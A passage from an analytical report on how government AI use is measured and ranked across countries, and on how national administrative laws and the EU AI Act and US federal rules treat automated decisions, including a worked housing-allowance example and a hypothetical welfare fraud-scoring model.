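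Vignettes work only if people judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves and understand her situation in the same way across countries. An official who has never seen an approved chatbot may understand it differently. Vignettes also make a questionnaire longer, but two or three would be a small addition to a survey that ranks countries largely on how their workers feel.

### The gap in official statistics

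National statistics offices could avoid the panel problem because they draw random samples and can often require people to answer. But their main surveys of technology use mostly leave out government. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks about AI in its yearly survey of businesses with at least ten employees, which excludes public administration. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of business conditions also asks about AI but excludes government agencies.

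One exception is Norway, whose statistics office surveys state bodies and municipalities about their digital technology. But a few national surveys with different questions can't support an international ranking.

Adding a question on AI to the labour force surveys that most rich countries already run would be a cheap improvement. These surveys use random samples and record each person's industry, so they could show how many people in public administration used AI at work in the past week. Pooling several rounds would cover far more public servants than the 300 or so per country in Public First's survey. The question would also capture unofficial use, which governments can't report.

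### What national auditors could find out

Auditors have another advantage, because they are independent of the ministries they examine and can usually demand documents. The twelve audit offices in the EUROSAI project chose nine topics by vote and wrote more than 92 questions on them, which called for yes-or-no, numerical or written answers. They grouped the written answers under common headings. Israel's audit office coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025.

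Even auditors couldn't get an answer to every question. Eleven countries said whether they had a defined AI budget, and only five broke down their spending, each using its own categories. In one breakdown, 49% went to supercomputers. These may mostly serve researchers, so a country could have a large AI budget and use very little AI in its public offices.

With so few countries, percentages make small differences look large. One country accounts for more than eight percentage points when twelve answer and 20 when five do. The results on alternative funding also seem to contain a mistake. The report says they come from ten responses, but the published shares of 67%, 56% and 22% are impossible with ten countries and match six, five and two out of nine.

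The report's examples of AI are not suitable for counting either, because one entry can cover several projects. Switzerland's list has ten entries, such as analysing pollen samples and examining aerial photographs. France's has four, one of which covers "various AI projects" at the interior ministry.

These gaps matter less than they would in an index, because the auditors did not combine their answers into a score. The auditors acknowledge that uneven measurement limits comparisons of infrastructure. Their answers are most useful for finding problems that many governments share. For example, eleven of the twelve countries named a shortage of staff and digital skills as a barrier, and that finding would still hold if one or two answers were wrong.

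### How weights decide a ranking

The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index (Iida and colleagues) is a composite index that groups 69 indicators into 14 dimensions and then into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The development and diffusion pillar covers the AI industry and the spread of AI through the economy. The resilience pillar covers how a government prepares for AI's social, economic and security effects.

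The choice of weights can decide which country comes first, as a simple example with two countries shows.

| Country | Policy | Use | Total with equal weights | Total with 40% policy, 60% use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90 | 40 | **65** | 60 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | **63** |

Country A leads if policy counts for more than about 45% of the total, and Country B leads if it counts for less. The right weights depend on whether the reader cares more about plans or practice, not on any fact about the two countries.

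The method of averaging also affects the ranking. If an index adds the scores, A's excellent strategy can make up for its low use. Some indexes instead multiply the scores and take a root, which gives a very low score more effect on the result. A then gets 60 (the square root of 90 × 40) and B gets about 62.4 (the square root of 60 × 65), so B comes first even with equal weights.

#### Reversals in a real index

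The same thing happens with the scores Iida and colleagues published. A simple average of the six pillars would rank Denmark 5th instead of its official 11th. China would fall from 8th to 12th, and Estonia would rise from 21st to 14th. The official ranking therefore can't be based on a simple average. Denmark's two lowest scores are for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, which suggests that these pillars count for more than the others.

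The previous edition's scores were easier to reproduce. UCLA's project page *Data Critique* says each score was the plain average of three pillars, and the 2024 scores reprinted in the EUROSAI report fit that rule. So the weighting seems to have changed along with the question and the indicators. Egypt's 14-place climb, reported in Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026), is therefore as hard to interpret as Ukraine's.

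France's lead over Britain depends on one pillar, public-sector adoption. Britain averages 83.3 on the other five pillars, and France averages 80.1. If those five have equal weights, France leads only when adoption counts for more than about 10% of the total. The evidence also conflicts most on adoption. Iida and colleagues score France 28 points higher than Britain, whereas Public First places French workers in a lower group than British ones. Both could be accurate, since the adoption pillar does not measure AI use alone.

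Errors in the data can reorder countries too. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the December results, in which Indonesia was 42nd and the Philippines 49th. In the corrected January table, the Philippines is 43rd and Indonesia 46th, so any December account of what the Philippines could learn from Indonesia would have needed reconsidering. China fell from 6th to 8th, while South Korea rose from 8th to 5th.

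#### Testing the weights

Index makers can show readers how much their choices affect the results. The OECD did this for its Digital Government Index, which covers digital government in general and gives equal weight to six dimensions. It recalculated the scores with 10,000 random sets of weights. Of the 42 countries, 15 scored above the average in at least 90% of the results, and 21 scored below it in at least 90%. Whether the other six scored above or below the average depended more on the weights.

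This supports dividing countries into broad groups much better than ranking them individually. Norway, Estonia, Ireland and Denmark all score 0.83, for instance, so their order from 5th to 8th means little. A similar test of the Oxford index would show whether Denmark belongs in the top five or just outside the top ten, or whether the data are too imprecise to distinguish the two.

However, random weights can't reveal wrong answers. If Israel failed to report nine systems, all 10,000 calculations would contain the same mistake. The OECD also found that answers within each dimension tend to be correlated, and it takes this as a sign that they measure one underlying thing. That is reasonable, but an official who says yes whenever there is doubt would produce the same pattern.

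### Whether the indexes agree

If several indexes made by different people rank countries similarly, that might be a reason to trust them. EUROSAI's auditors checked for such agreement between the 2024 Oxford index, the Global AI Index by the British media company Tortoise, and the Global Innovation Index, published by a United Nations agency. They calculated ten correlations across ten countries, presumably leaving out Albania and North Macedonia because Tortoise doesn't rank them.

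A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when there is no such relationship. The auditors gave no margins of error, but there is a standard way to estimate them. First, convert the correlation to a new scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, the 95% margin is 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of countries. For a correlation of 0.53 and ten countries, z is 0.59 and the margin is 0.74, so the interval runs from −0.15 to 1.33. Converting those limits back gives correlations from −0.15 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be slightly negative, absent or very strong.

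The table applies this to five of the auditors' results. Because some indexes use scores and others use ranks, where a lower number is better, the signs are adjusted so that a positive number means agreement.

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oxford technology sector and Tortoise innovation | 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Oxford technology sector and Global Innovation Index human capital | 0.87 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
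| Oxford data and infrastructure and Global Innovation Index business sophistication | 0.71 | 0.15 to 0.93 |
| Oxford data and infrastructure and Tortoise innovation | 0.53 | −0.15 to 0.87 |
| Oxford data and infrastructure and Global Innovation Index infrastructure | 0.32 | −0.39 to 0.79 |

The first two results are strong even with so few countries, but the rest are too uncertain to support fine distinctions. For example, the difference between 0.32 and 0.71 could easily be chance, because their intervals overlap almost completely. The auditors rely partly on that difference to conclude that infrastructure has little effect unless a country also develops its businesses or research.

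The correlation of 0.32 between the two indexes' measures of infrastructure also has a simpler explanation, which is that the indexes most likely define infrastructure differently. The correlation doesn't show whether building data centres helps a country use AI, because neither measure records what happened after the money was spent.

Agreement between indexes can be misleading as well. Rich countries tend to have more graduates, more technology companies and more research, so two indexes that count these things will rank countries similarly even if neither measures AI in government. Index makers also reuse each other's data. The OECD also uses its survey answers on government AI use in a second product, the OECD.AI Index, so any mistake in Israel's answer would appear in both.

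Most importantly for comparing governments, none of the auditors' ten correlations includes a measure of how much AI public bodies use. The Oxford index they used had a government pillar, but they correlated only its pillars on the technology sector and on data and infrastructure.

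## How administrative law and public-service traditions shape the use of AI

An administrative tradition is the lasting pattern of law and habit that shapes how a country's officials decide cases, record their decisions and answer for them. One country's housing clerk may apply a formula and sign the result, while another's may weigh up each family's circumstances, which is much harder to automate. Rankings of governments don't account for these differences in what officials do and how they do it.

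### Four Western traditions

*Tradition and Public Administration* (Painter and Peters, 2010) sorts countries by how the state relates to society, how close officials are to politicians, whether officials mainly apply law or manage programmes, and who holds officials to account. These criteria produce four families of Western countries.

Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands form the Germanic family. Public law covers every area of administration there, and officials traditionally need legal training. A German official deciding on a permit works rather like a judge, finding the right rule and applying it. France and southern Europe belong to the Napoleonic family, which is just as legalistic but more centralised. In France, a small elite from a few schools runs the administration. In southern Europe, officials often satisfy the rules on paper and get things done through informal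 arrangements.

In the Anglo-American tradition, which includes Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, officials see their job mainly as management and care most about whether a programme works. Painter and Peters describe lawyers in this tradition as "on tap, not on top". British officials answer mainly to parliament, while courts are more active in the United States. The Nordic countries combine a strong state with large welfare services and unusually open access to official documents. In Sweden, small ministries loosely oversee agencies that decide cases on their own.

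In another standard work on public management, Christopher Pollitt and Geert Bouckaert distinguish more simply between two cultures. In a *Rechtsstaat*, or state under law, an official first asks what the law requires. In a "public interest" culture such as Britain's, the law is less prominent, and officials are expected to be fair, practical and independent. If this distinction carries over to AI, Germans can be expected to argue about whether a statute permits an automated decision, and the British about whether the system works and saves money.

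### Other families, and doubts about all of them

Latin America's administrative tradition goes back to Spanish and Portuguese rule. Spain wrote detailed laws with little regard for local conditions, and its colonial officials could reply to them, "I obey but I do not execute". After independence, local elites borrowed the Napoleonic model, but Painter and Peters describe a lasting gap between strict formal rules and their selective application, often as personal favours. Where that gap persists, a law on automated decisions is weak evidence of how benefits offices make those decisions in practice.

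East Asian states mostly combine local traditions with imported ones. Japan's leaders copied Prussian institutions in the late nineteenth century and recast Japanese traditions to fit them. China and Vietnam share the Confucian ideal of recruiting officials on merit, but they also inherited the Soviet system, in which a party cell holds the real authority in each office. Senior officials there often have to meet political targets. If AI adoption becomes a target, officials have a reason to report as many AI projects as they can. A German official might prefer to call the same tool ordinary software.

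Many scholars think these families are too coarse. In *Patterns of bureaucracy*, Jugl (2025) reviewed 505 publications that used the idea of administrative traditions and found that 121 never explained what they meant by it. Some critics she cites call the classification "circular" or "tautological" because researchers assume the families exist and then use them to explain differences between countries. Mavrot and colleagues question the usual sharp contrast between a "stateless" Anglo-Saxon tradition and a European one built around the state.

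Jugl tried to replace the families with measurements. She scored 49 countries on ten features, looked for features that tend to go together, and found two dimensions. The first, citizen orientation, is high where officials serve the public more than they serve politicians or themselves. The second, structural concentration, is high where a large central state works under uniform rules. Together, they account for 48% of the variation in the ten features, so they don't capture about half of the measured differences between these administrations.

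Countries in the same family tend to have similar profiles, but there are large exceptions. The Netherlands, which Painter and Peters group with Germany, has one of the profiles most like Denmark's. Estonia, Hungary and Russia are far apart despite their shared Soviet past. None of the 49 countries is in Africa, and few are dictatorships.

### From office habits to software

Rules are harder to automate when they give officials discretion, the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. Programmers can easily code a rule that pays a fixed sum to every household below a certain income, but a rule about helping families in "particular hardship" is much harder. Legalism could lead to more automation or less. Legalistic countries tend to write down more of their rules, which gives programmers more to work with, but they are also more likely to insist that a statute authorize a program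 before it is used.

Traditions also differ in what an official has to write down. Officials in Germany and France must usually give reasons for a decision against someone. English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons, according to *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), but officials must consider all relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant. The same test could apply to the data used to train a model. In Sweden, the record of a written decision must name the person who made it, but an automated decision may have no such person. Some Swedish agencies have an express exemption for automated decisions, and others simply leave the name out.

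Automation also requires data that a computer can fetch. Swedes have had a personal identity number since 1947, so an agency can combine data on their address, income and household from different registers. Germans are much warier of linking records, partly because of a 1983 Constitutional Court ruling on the census that recognised a right to control one's own data. Germany did not pass a law to use the tax number as a common key across registers until 2021. Linking registers means one wrong entry can affect several benefits, but where registers aren't linked, applicants have to prove the same facts repeatedly, and some give up.

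People in Germany and France can challenge wrong government decisions in specialised administrative courts. In the Nordic and Baltic countries, courts play little part in controlling digital administration and ombudsmen seem to take the lead, according to TemaNord (2024), a report by legal scholars for the Nordic Council of Ministers. An ombudsman can investigate a faulty system after a single complaint, or without one, and ask the agency to fix it for everyone. A court can force the agency to act, but usually only for the person who sued. A family that has lost €80 a month may not think a lawsuit is worth it.

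Public access to government documents also differs by country. Sweden has had a right to see official documents since 1766. France passed its access law in 1978, and people whose requests are refused can turn to a special commission. Germany's federal law dates only from 2006. Before then, officials generally had to show files only to people involved in a case.

A case about university admissions gave the French right constitutional force. A students' union wanted to see the algorithms that universities used to sort applicants, but a 2018 law limited this information to the applicants themselves. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) sets out the background to the ruling. The court accepted the limit while admissions were under way, but required each university to publish its criteria afterwards and say how far it had used algorithms.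 *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) interprets the ruling as giving third parties a right to a general explanation, which they do not have under EU data protection law.

### Four laws on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to all four countries compared below, bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. But a country may allow such decisions by law if it adds suitable safeguards. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that, by 2021, eight EU members and Britain had addressed these decisions in their national data protection laws. Some countries, including Germany and Finland, also address them in their administrative law.

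#### Germany

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Ludwigs and Velling date to January 2017, is a single sentence. In the wording on Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a computer may issue a decision entirely by itself only if three conditions hold:

1. Another legal provision permits it.
2. The authority has no discretion over the outcome.
3. The authority has no margin of assessment, meaning freedom in judging whether a vague legal term fits the case.

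The broadcasting fee is a typical example, because nearly every household owes the same amount. Gesetze-Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically and repeats the two limits on judgement.

Section 35a doesn't mention machine learning, but it leaves little for a learning system to do because the law must already dictate the result. However, Ludwigs and Velling note that older German rules on automated decisions allow exceptions to the duties to hear the person first and to give reasons. Someone could therefore receive a fully automated decision without having had a chance to correct the facts.

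The rule also varies within Germany, because the states have their own procedure acts. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021) adopted a version of section 35a along with a safeguard that requires the authority to consider any relevant fact a person reports that the automated process would miss. In Bavaria, a bill before the Bayerischer Landtag proposed allowing full automation without the three conditions.

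#### Finland

Finland's law, in force since May 2023, is the most precise of the four. The computer must follow rules that people set in advance based on the applicable law, and this requirement excludes machine learning. Only decisions that don't require case-by-case judgement can be automated. The authority must tell people that a computer made the decision and let them challenge it free of charge, and an official must handle the challenge. Existing systems had 18 months to comply, according to the pension company Varma's *Automated decision-making*.

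Before switching a system on, a Finnish authority must also document the system's rules, check its quality and adopt a formal deployment decision. The patent and registration office, PRH, publishes its deployment decisions online. The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) adopts a separate decision, with legal grounds, for each type of matter it automates, according to its page *Automated decision-making*.

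The rules have two gaps. First, officials must decide in advance whether a type of case ever needs individual judgement, and that decision also requires judgement. TemaNord warns that a questionable choice could become routine, because the board that oversees the documentation has few binding powers. Second, the rules don't cover software that only helps an official. PRH explains that when its system drafts a decision and an official handles the case, the decision does not legally count as automated.

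EU law may be stricter on the second point. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A public authority whose officials nearly always accept a computer's recommendation could face the same argument.

Parliament made an exception for tax and customs, where a computer may also decide some requests to correct a decision. The exception goes further than the general law but received less scrutiny, with 27 expert opinions compared with more than 60.

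#### Sweden

Section 28 of Sweden's 2017 Administrative Procedure Act sets out who can take decisions and adds only that a decision may "be made automatically". It doesn't exclude discretionary cases or machine learning, and agencies don't need permission in another statute to automate decisions. The government regarded the section as restating existing law and wanted to make further automation easier.

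When Swedish agencies use automated systems, they must still make lawful decisions, treat people equally and follow the general duties to hear those affected and give reasons. But TemaNord found no general national rule that requires an agency to test an automated system beforehand or have a person supervise it. The government considers the ordinary procedural protections sufficient, but the country's data protection authority has questioned whether they meet the EU's standard. In 2018, an official inquiry proposed that agencies should be able to explain how algorithms affect their decisions, but the government never introduced the provision.

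#### France

France allows more automation than Finland but requires more explanation than Sweden. Under a 2016 law, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. On request, it must also explain the main features of the process, including the data and the weight of each factor. A rapporteur in the Sénat, the upper house, proposed making decisions void if they lacked the notice, and since July 2020 this has applied to decisions that a computer makes alone.

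In 2018, French senators asked the Constitutional Council to strike down a law that widened the use of decisions made by algorithm alone. The Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must set the criteria in advance and understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in plain terms, how it was applied to them. A human must also deal with any administrative appeal. If secrecy rules prevent the authority from explaining how the algorithm works, it can't rely on the algorithm alone.

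France's Constitutional Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This does not rule out a model that learned from past cases and then stopped changing, so the restriction is narrower than the ban on machine learning it is sometimes described as. The duty to explain may be the bigger obstacle, because it is hard to give a claimant a detailed and intelligible account of a large neural network. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale used nearly the same wording on explanation, and its stated aim was to keep out deep learning that officials could no longer explain.

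### One housing allowance in four countries

Suppose each country paid the same housing allowance:

monthly allowance = 70% of rent − 20% of income

An official can pay more in cases of "particular hardship". Anna's rent is €800 and she earns €1,600 a month, so she should get €560 − €320 = €240. But last month her employer also paid her €400 that it had owed her since spring, so the income register shows €2,000. A computer that treats that as her normal monthly income will give her €160, which is €80 too little.

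| Country | Can a computer calculate the allowance alone? | Can it decide on hardship alone? | Main national record of the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, under social law | Probably not | The statute |
| Finland | Yes | No | Published deployment decision |
| Sweden | Yes | No express ban | None required in general |
| France | Yes | Only by criteria fixed in advance | Notice on the decision |

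In Germany, housing benefit falls under the Social Code, which has its own procedure. Section 31a of the code's tenth book allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and a claim of hardship would presumably be such a reason. Section 35a of the general administrative procedure act, by contrast, seems to require a special statute for full automation, so comparing only countries' general procedure acts would give the wrong result for one of the services that people in Germany use most.

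The calculator probably wouldn't count as AI in any of the four countries, because it follows a fixed formula. Finland would have the clearest record of it, but as an automated decision system, so a search for AI would miss it. If the Finnish agency instead used machine learning to suggest which applications an official should examine closely, the general rules wouldn't require a deployment decision, so this riskier tool could leave less of a public record than the calculator.

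#### Which mistakes become likelier

A German municipal clerk working from Anna's payslips may notice the back payment and ignore it. He may also type a number wrongly or take months to reach her file, and a clerk in the next town might treat the same payment differently. Such errors affect one family at a time.

Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, already makes automated decisions, according to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*. During the drafting of the law, Åbo Akademi, a Finnish university, suggested in its consultation response that each of Kela's benefits might need its own legal basis for automation. If Kela had wrongly decided that income never needs individual judgement, everyone with a back payment would get too little. If there were 5,000 such families, together they would lose €400,000 a month. But the rules would be on file, and one correction could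 fix all 5,000 cases.

A Swedish agency could also try to automate the hardship clause and make the same mistake. A model might learn from past decisions that single parents usually qualify and childless tenants usually don't, and then refuse a childless tenant with an unusual but genuine problem. The agency would still have to justify the refusal, but no general rule would stop it from automating the clause in the first place. Sweden does protect people better against delay. Under the act in Svensk författningssamling (2017), the official law gazette, an applicant who has waited six months can demand a decision, and the agency must either decide within four weeks or reject the demand, which the applicant can appeal.

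In France, Anna could ask how the computer reached €160 and would learn that it had used an income of €2,000. That is probably the easiest way to find this error, as long as she asks. French law also bars fully automated decisions that use health data, as a list of safeguards from the Assemblée nationale shows, so a computer could not decide the allowance alone if it depended on a disability.

An authority could avoid many of these rules by having an official approve each result with a click. A report on Vie publique, the French government's information site, questions both how much humans contribute to decisions described as only "partly automated" and the quality of the explanations people receive.

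All four systems leave much of the checking to the applicant. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, who studied the submissions on Finland's law, found that reformers had largely overlooked ordinary citizens' perspective. The University of Helsinki's announcement describes citizens as becoming "quality controllers". People who don't understand the decision letter, or who assume the computer must be right, will be poor at catching errors. These are predictions from the rules, and actual error rates could differ.

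### Tradition, money, technology and politics

Countries that share an administrative tradition can still regulate automation differently. Sweden and Finland have a common Nordic tradition and legal history, and both are wealthy and have advanced digital services. Yet Finland excludes machine learning from automated decisions, while Sweden sets no express limits. Part of the reason seems to be Finland's own constitutional tradition. Finnish lawmakers had to fit automation into a system in which individual officials can face criminal charges or damages claims for their mistakes, and a parliamentary committee checked the bill against the constitution.

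Countries within other legal families also differ on automated decisions. Austria's National Council, the lower house, voted in September 2026 for a general legal basis for fully automated decisions and for benefits that people receive without applying, as APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports. The digital rights group epicenter.works had criticised the rule on automated decisions as unclear and too broad in *AVG*. In Spain, most legal scholars reject full automation where officials have discretion, according to *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024). Their view is closer to Germany's position than to France's. Argentina bans solely automated decisions by default, unlike Brazil.

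Digital capacity is a strong rival explanation for differences in how governments use AI. A law that permits automation has little effect if the data are on paper. Germany has allowed some fully automated decisions since 2017, but the federal government aims to make its main services fully digital by the end of 2029, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Regierung benennt Hürden bei der Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026). Estonia and Denmark both have some of the most digital public services in the world, although Estonia, unlike Denmark, has a Soviet administrative past.

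Jugl's measurements allow a rough statistical test, though of online services rather than AI. Countries with higher citizen orientation tend to have better online services. The correlation is 0.54, so citizen orientation accounts for about 29% of the variation. Structural concentration has almost no relationship with online services (0.07). Citizen orientation also has a correlation of 0.93 with low perceived corruption, so it may mostly reflect good government in general, which tends to go with wealth. Jugl did not control for income here, so the result can't show that tradition matters more than wealth.

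Public attitudes to automated decisions don't simply follow the law either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public-opinion research, reports that a study of Estonia, Germany and Sweden by Anne Kaun, Stefan Larsson and Anu Masso found trust in automated public decisions highest in Germany and concern about the risks highest in Sweden. The researchers linked these differences to the history of each welfare state. Swedes may also be more worried because they have more experience of automation, but three countries are too few to tell.

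The effect of party politics is harder to isolate. Governments can push automation in the areas they care about most, whatever their country's administrative tradition. In October 2026, for example, the German government had a bill before parliament to expand the use of AI in migration administration (Deutscher Bundestag, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, 2026). That may reflect the political importance of migration more than Germany's administrative tradition.

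Administrative tradition seems to explain how countries argue about automation better than how much they automate. Germans ask for a legal basis and the French for an explanation, but these demands don't show how many decisions computers make in either country. Comparing German states could provide a better test than any ranking of countries, because the states share a legal tradition and most social law but can have different procedure acts. If one state relaxed its rules and a similar neighbour didn't, researchers could compare how quickly the two decide the same kind of case, how many errors they make and how many they later correct.

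## How different national rules treat the same system

General administrative law applies to official decisions no matter how officials make them. Several governments have added AI-specific rules, and the same software can be subject to many requirements in one country and almost none in another.

Suppose a national welfare agency pays housing support to 400,000 people. It buys a machine-learning model trained on past investigations to predict which claims are likely to be fraudulent. Every month the model scores each claimant from 0 to 100, using facts such as age, household size, changes of address and late forms. Investigators then review the 2,000 people with the highest scores. They ask for bank statements and can stop a payment, which the model can't do itself.

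Being on that list can hurt an honest claimant. Her money may arrive late while an investigator reviews her file, or she may give up her claim because she can't find a document. Many of the rules below give people rights when an official decides against them, so those rules may offer little to someone the agency investigates for three months and then clears.

### Is fraud scoring high-risk in the EU?

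The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems and lists the relevant uses in Annex III. Point 5(a), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers AI that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons" for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It doesn't mention fraud, so the agency could argue that its model only predicts dishonesty and that the investigator decides eligibility separately.

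That argument looks weak. Point 5(b), on credit scores, exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, but 5(a) has no such exemption, which suggests the lawmakers left it out deliberately. *Recital 58*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, also includes systems that determine "whether beneficiaries are legitimately entitled" to a benefit, which is roughly what a fraud check does.

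The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a system very similar to the agency's model. It flags sickness benefit applications that may be fraudulent, and an official then handles them. The Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The example concerns new applications, whereas the agency scores people who already receive money. However, the guidelines also cover eligibility checks made after a payment decision, including those that find someone has received too much.

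The supplier probably could not use the exceptions in Article 6(3). These exempt listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and a score could be seen as preparation for a human investigation. However, they never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour, reliability or finances. The guidelines apply this rule to a tool that gives job applicants risk scores, and a claimant's fraud score seems no different.

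The model is very likely high-risk, as long as it counts as AI. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them, but notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The line between high-risk and exempt systems is sometimes odd. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, but one that looks up the claimant's age is exempt. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt, provided the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A busy caseworker may skip that review, and a summary that leaves out a diagnosis can cause someone to lose a benefit as easily as a bad score can.

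The guidelines also leave tax relief out of point 5(a), on the grounds that it is not a benefit as such. If one country pays parents €100 a month and its neighbour takes €100 a month off their tax bill, a model used to detect parents who claim for a child who doesn't exist would be high-risk in the first country and probably not in the second, at least under this heading. Counts of high-risk systems will therefore differ between EU countries partly because of how each one delivers support.

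### What the supplier and the agency must do

The supplier classifies the system. If it claims an exception, it must document its reasoning and still enter the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened that entry, so suppliers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system exempt. National authorities can still request the full reasoning, but the public will see less of it. The American inventory has already shown that a reclassification is hard to judge without reasons.

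If the system is high-risk, the supplier must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The supplier then certifies its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require an outside inspection for this category.

The agency has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the model. Under Article 27 of the Act, the assessment must set out:

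- how the agency will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what specific harm it could do to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

In a good assessment of the fraud model, the agency would estimate how many of the 2,000 people on each month's list are honest, and check whether the model flags people who move often because they rent cheap rooms. But it could write a poor assessment that states only that investigators check every case. The agency must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but it doesn't need approval before using the model. The Act also doesn't limit the share of people on the list who are honest.

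The agency then registers its use of the model in the database, with a summary of the assessment. This entry is public because the system concerns benefits. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. If prosecutors used a similar model to profile suspects in benefit fraud cases, its entry would go there.

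This secrecy, like the Dutch exception for criminal investigations, can protect police work but makes the public count too low. A short public entry naming the authority and the general purpose would seem to reveal very little.

Claimants have a right to know that the agency uses the model to help make decisions about them. If the agency stops a claimant's payment on the basis of the score, the claimant can demand an explanation of the main reasons for the decision and the model's role in it, and can also complain to the market surveillance authority. A claimant the agency investigates and then clears can complain too, but may have no adverse decision for the agency to explain.

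The market surveillance authority can order the agency or supplier to fix the system or withdraw it. Equality bodies and other rights watchdogs can obtain documents through that authority, and the Omnibus preserves any powers they have to ask the agency directly. Suppliers can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined at all, so a welfare agency might receive a large fine in one country and only a warning in another for the same breach.

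### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council say the delay happened mainly because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. Standards matter because a supplier that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

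The duties don't legally depend on the standards, though it is reasonable not to want thousands of organisations to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. An agency could have carried out the rights assessment in 2026, because it doesn't need a standard to work out whom its fraud model could harm. Until the new rules apply, claimants have to rely mainly on data protection and administrative law.

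A high-risk system that a public agency starts using before December 2027 doesn't have to comply with the high-risk rules until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. This grace period also covers later copies of the same model. A supplier could sell a fraud-detection model to one city in November 2027 and an identical one to another city in 2029, and neither city's system would have to comply until August 2030.

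This gives agencies a reason to buy early and then leave the design alone. If the agency discovered in 2028 that its model was unfair to people who move often, a thorough redesign would make all the duties apply two years sooner than if it did nothing.

### The United States

The main US federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. According to the OECD, it requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI. The memorandum binds only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, so it does not cover many of the fraud-detection models that affect poor Americans.

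If the housing agency is federal, the memorandum treats its AI as high-impact when the output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI that helps decide on federal benefits is high-impact, and this category appears to include fraud detection. But the agency can rebut the presumption in writing. For example, it could say that the bank statements, rather than the score, are the principal basis for stopping a payment.

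That would be true of the payment but not of the investigation, since the score is almost the only reason an investigator opened one file instead of another. Agencies and their watchdogs disagree about this, as the Small Business Administration and its inspector general did over a pilot for detecting loan fraud.

Agencies also differ in how often they label a use high-impact. GovExec reported that 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department runs hospitals, which explains part of this, but its list also includes a voice bot for call centres. An agency that labels such a bot high-impact will look riskier than one that finds a reason to exclude its fraud model.

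If the agency accepts the label, it must test the model in conditions close to real use before deploying it, and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the model must review the assessment, and an official must formally accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the model, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If the model doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

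Agencies can be excused from these practices in two ways. The chief AI officer can waive a practice, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. In both cases, the agency that wants to use the model also decides whether to relax the rules.

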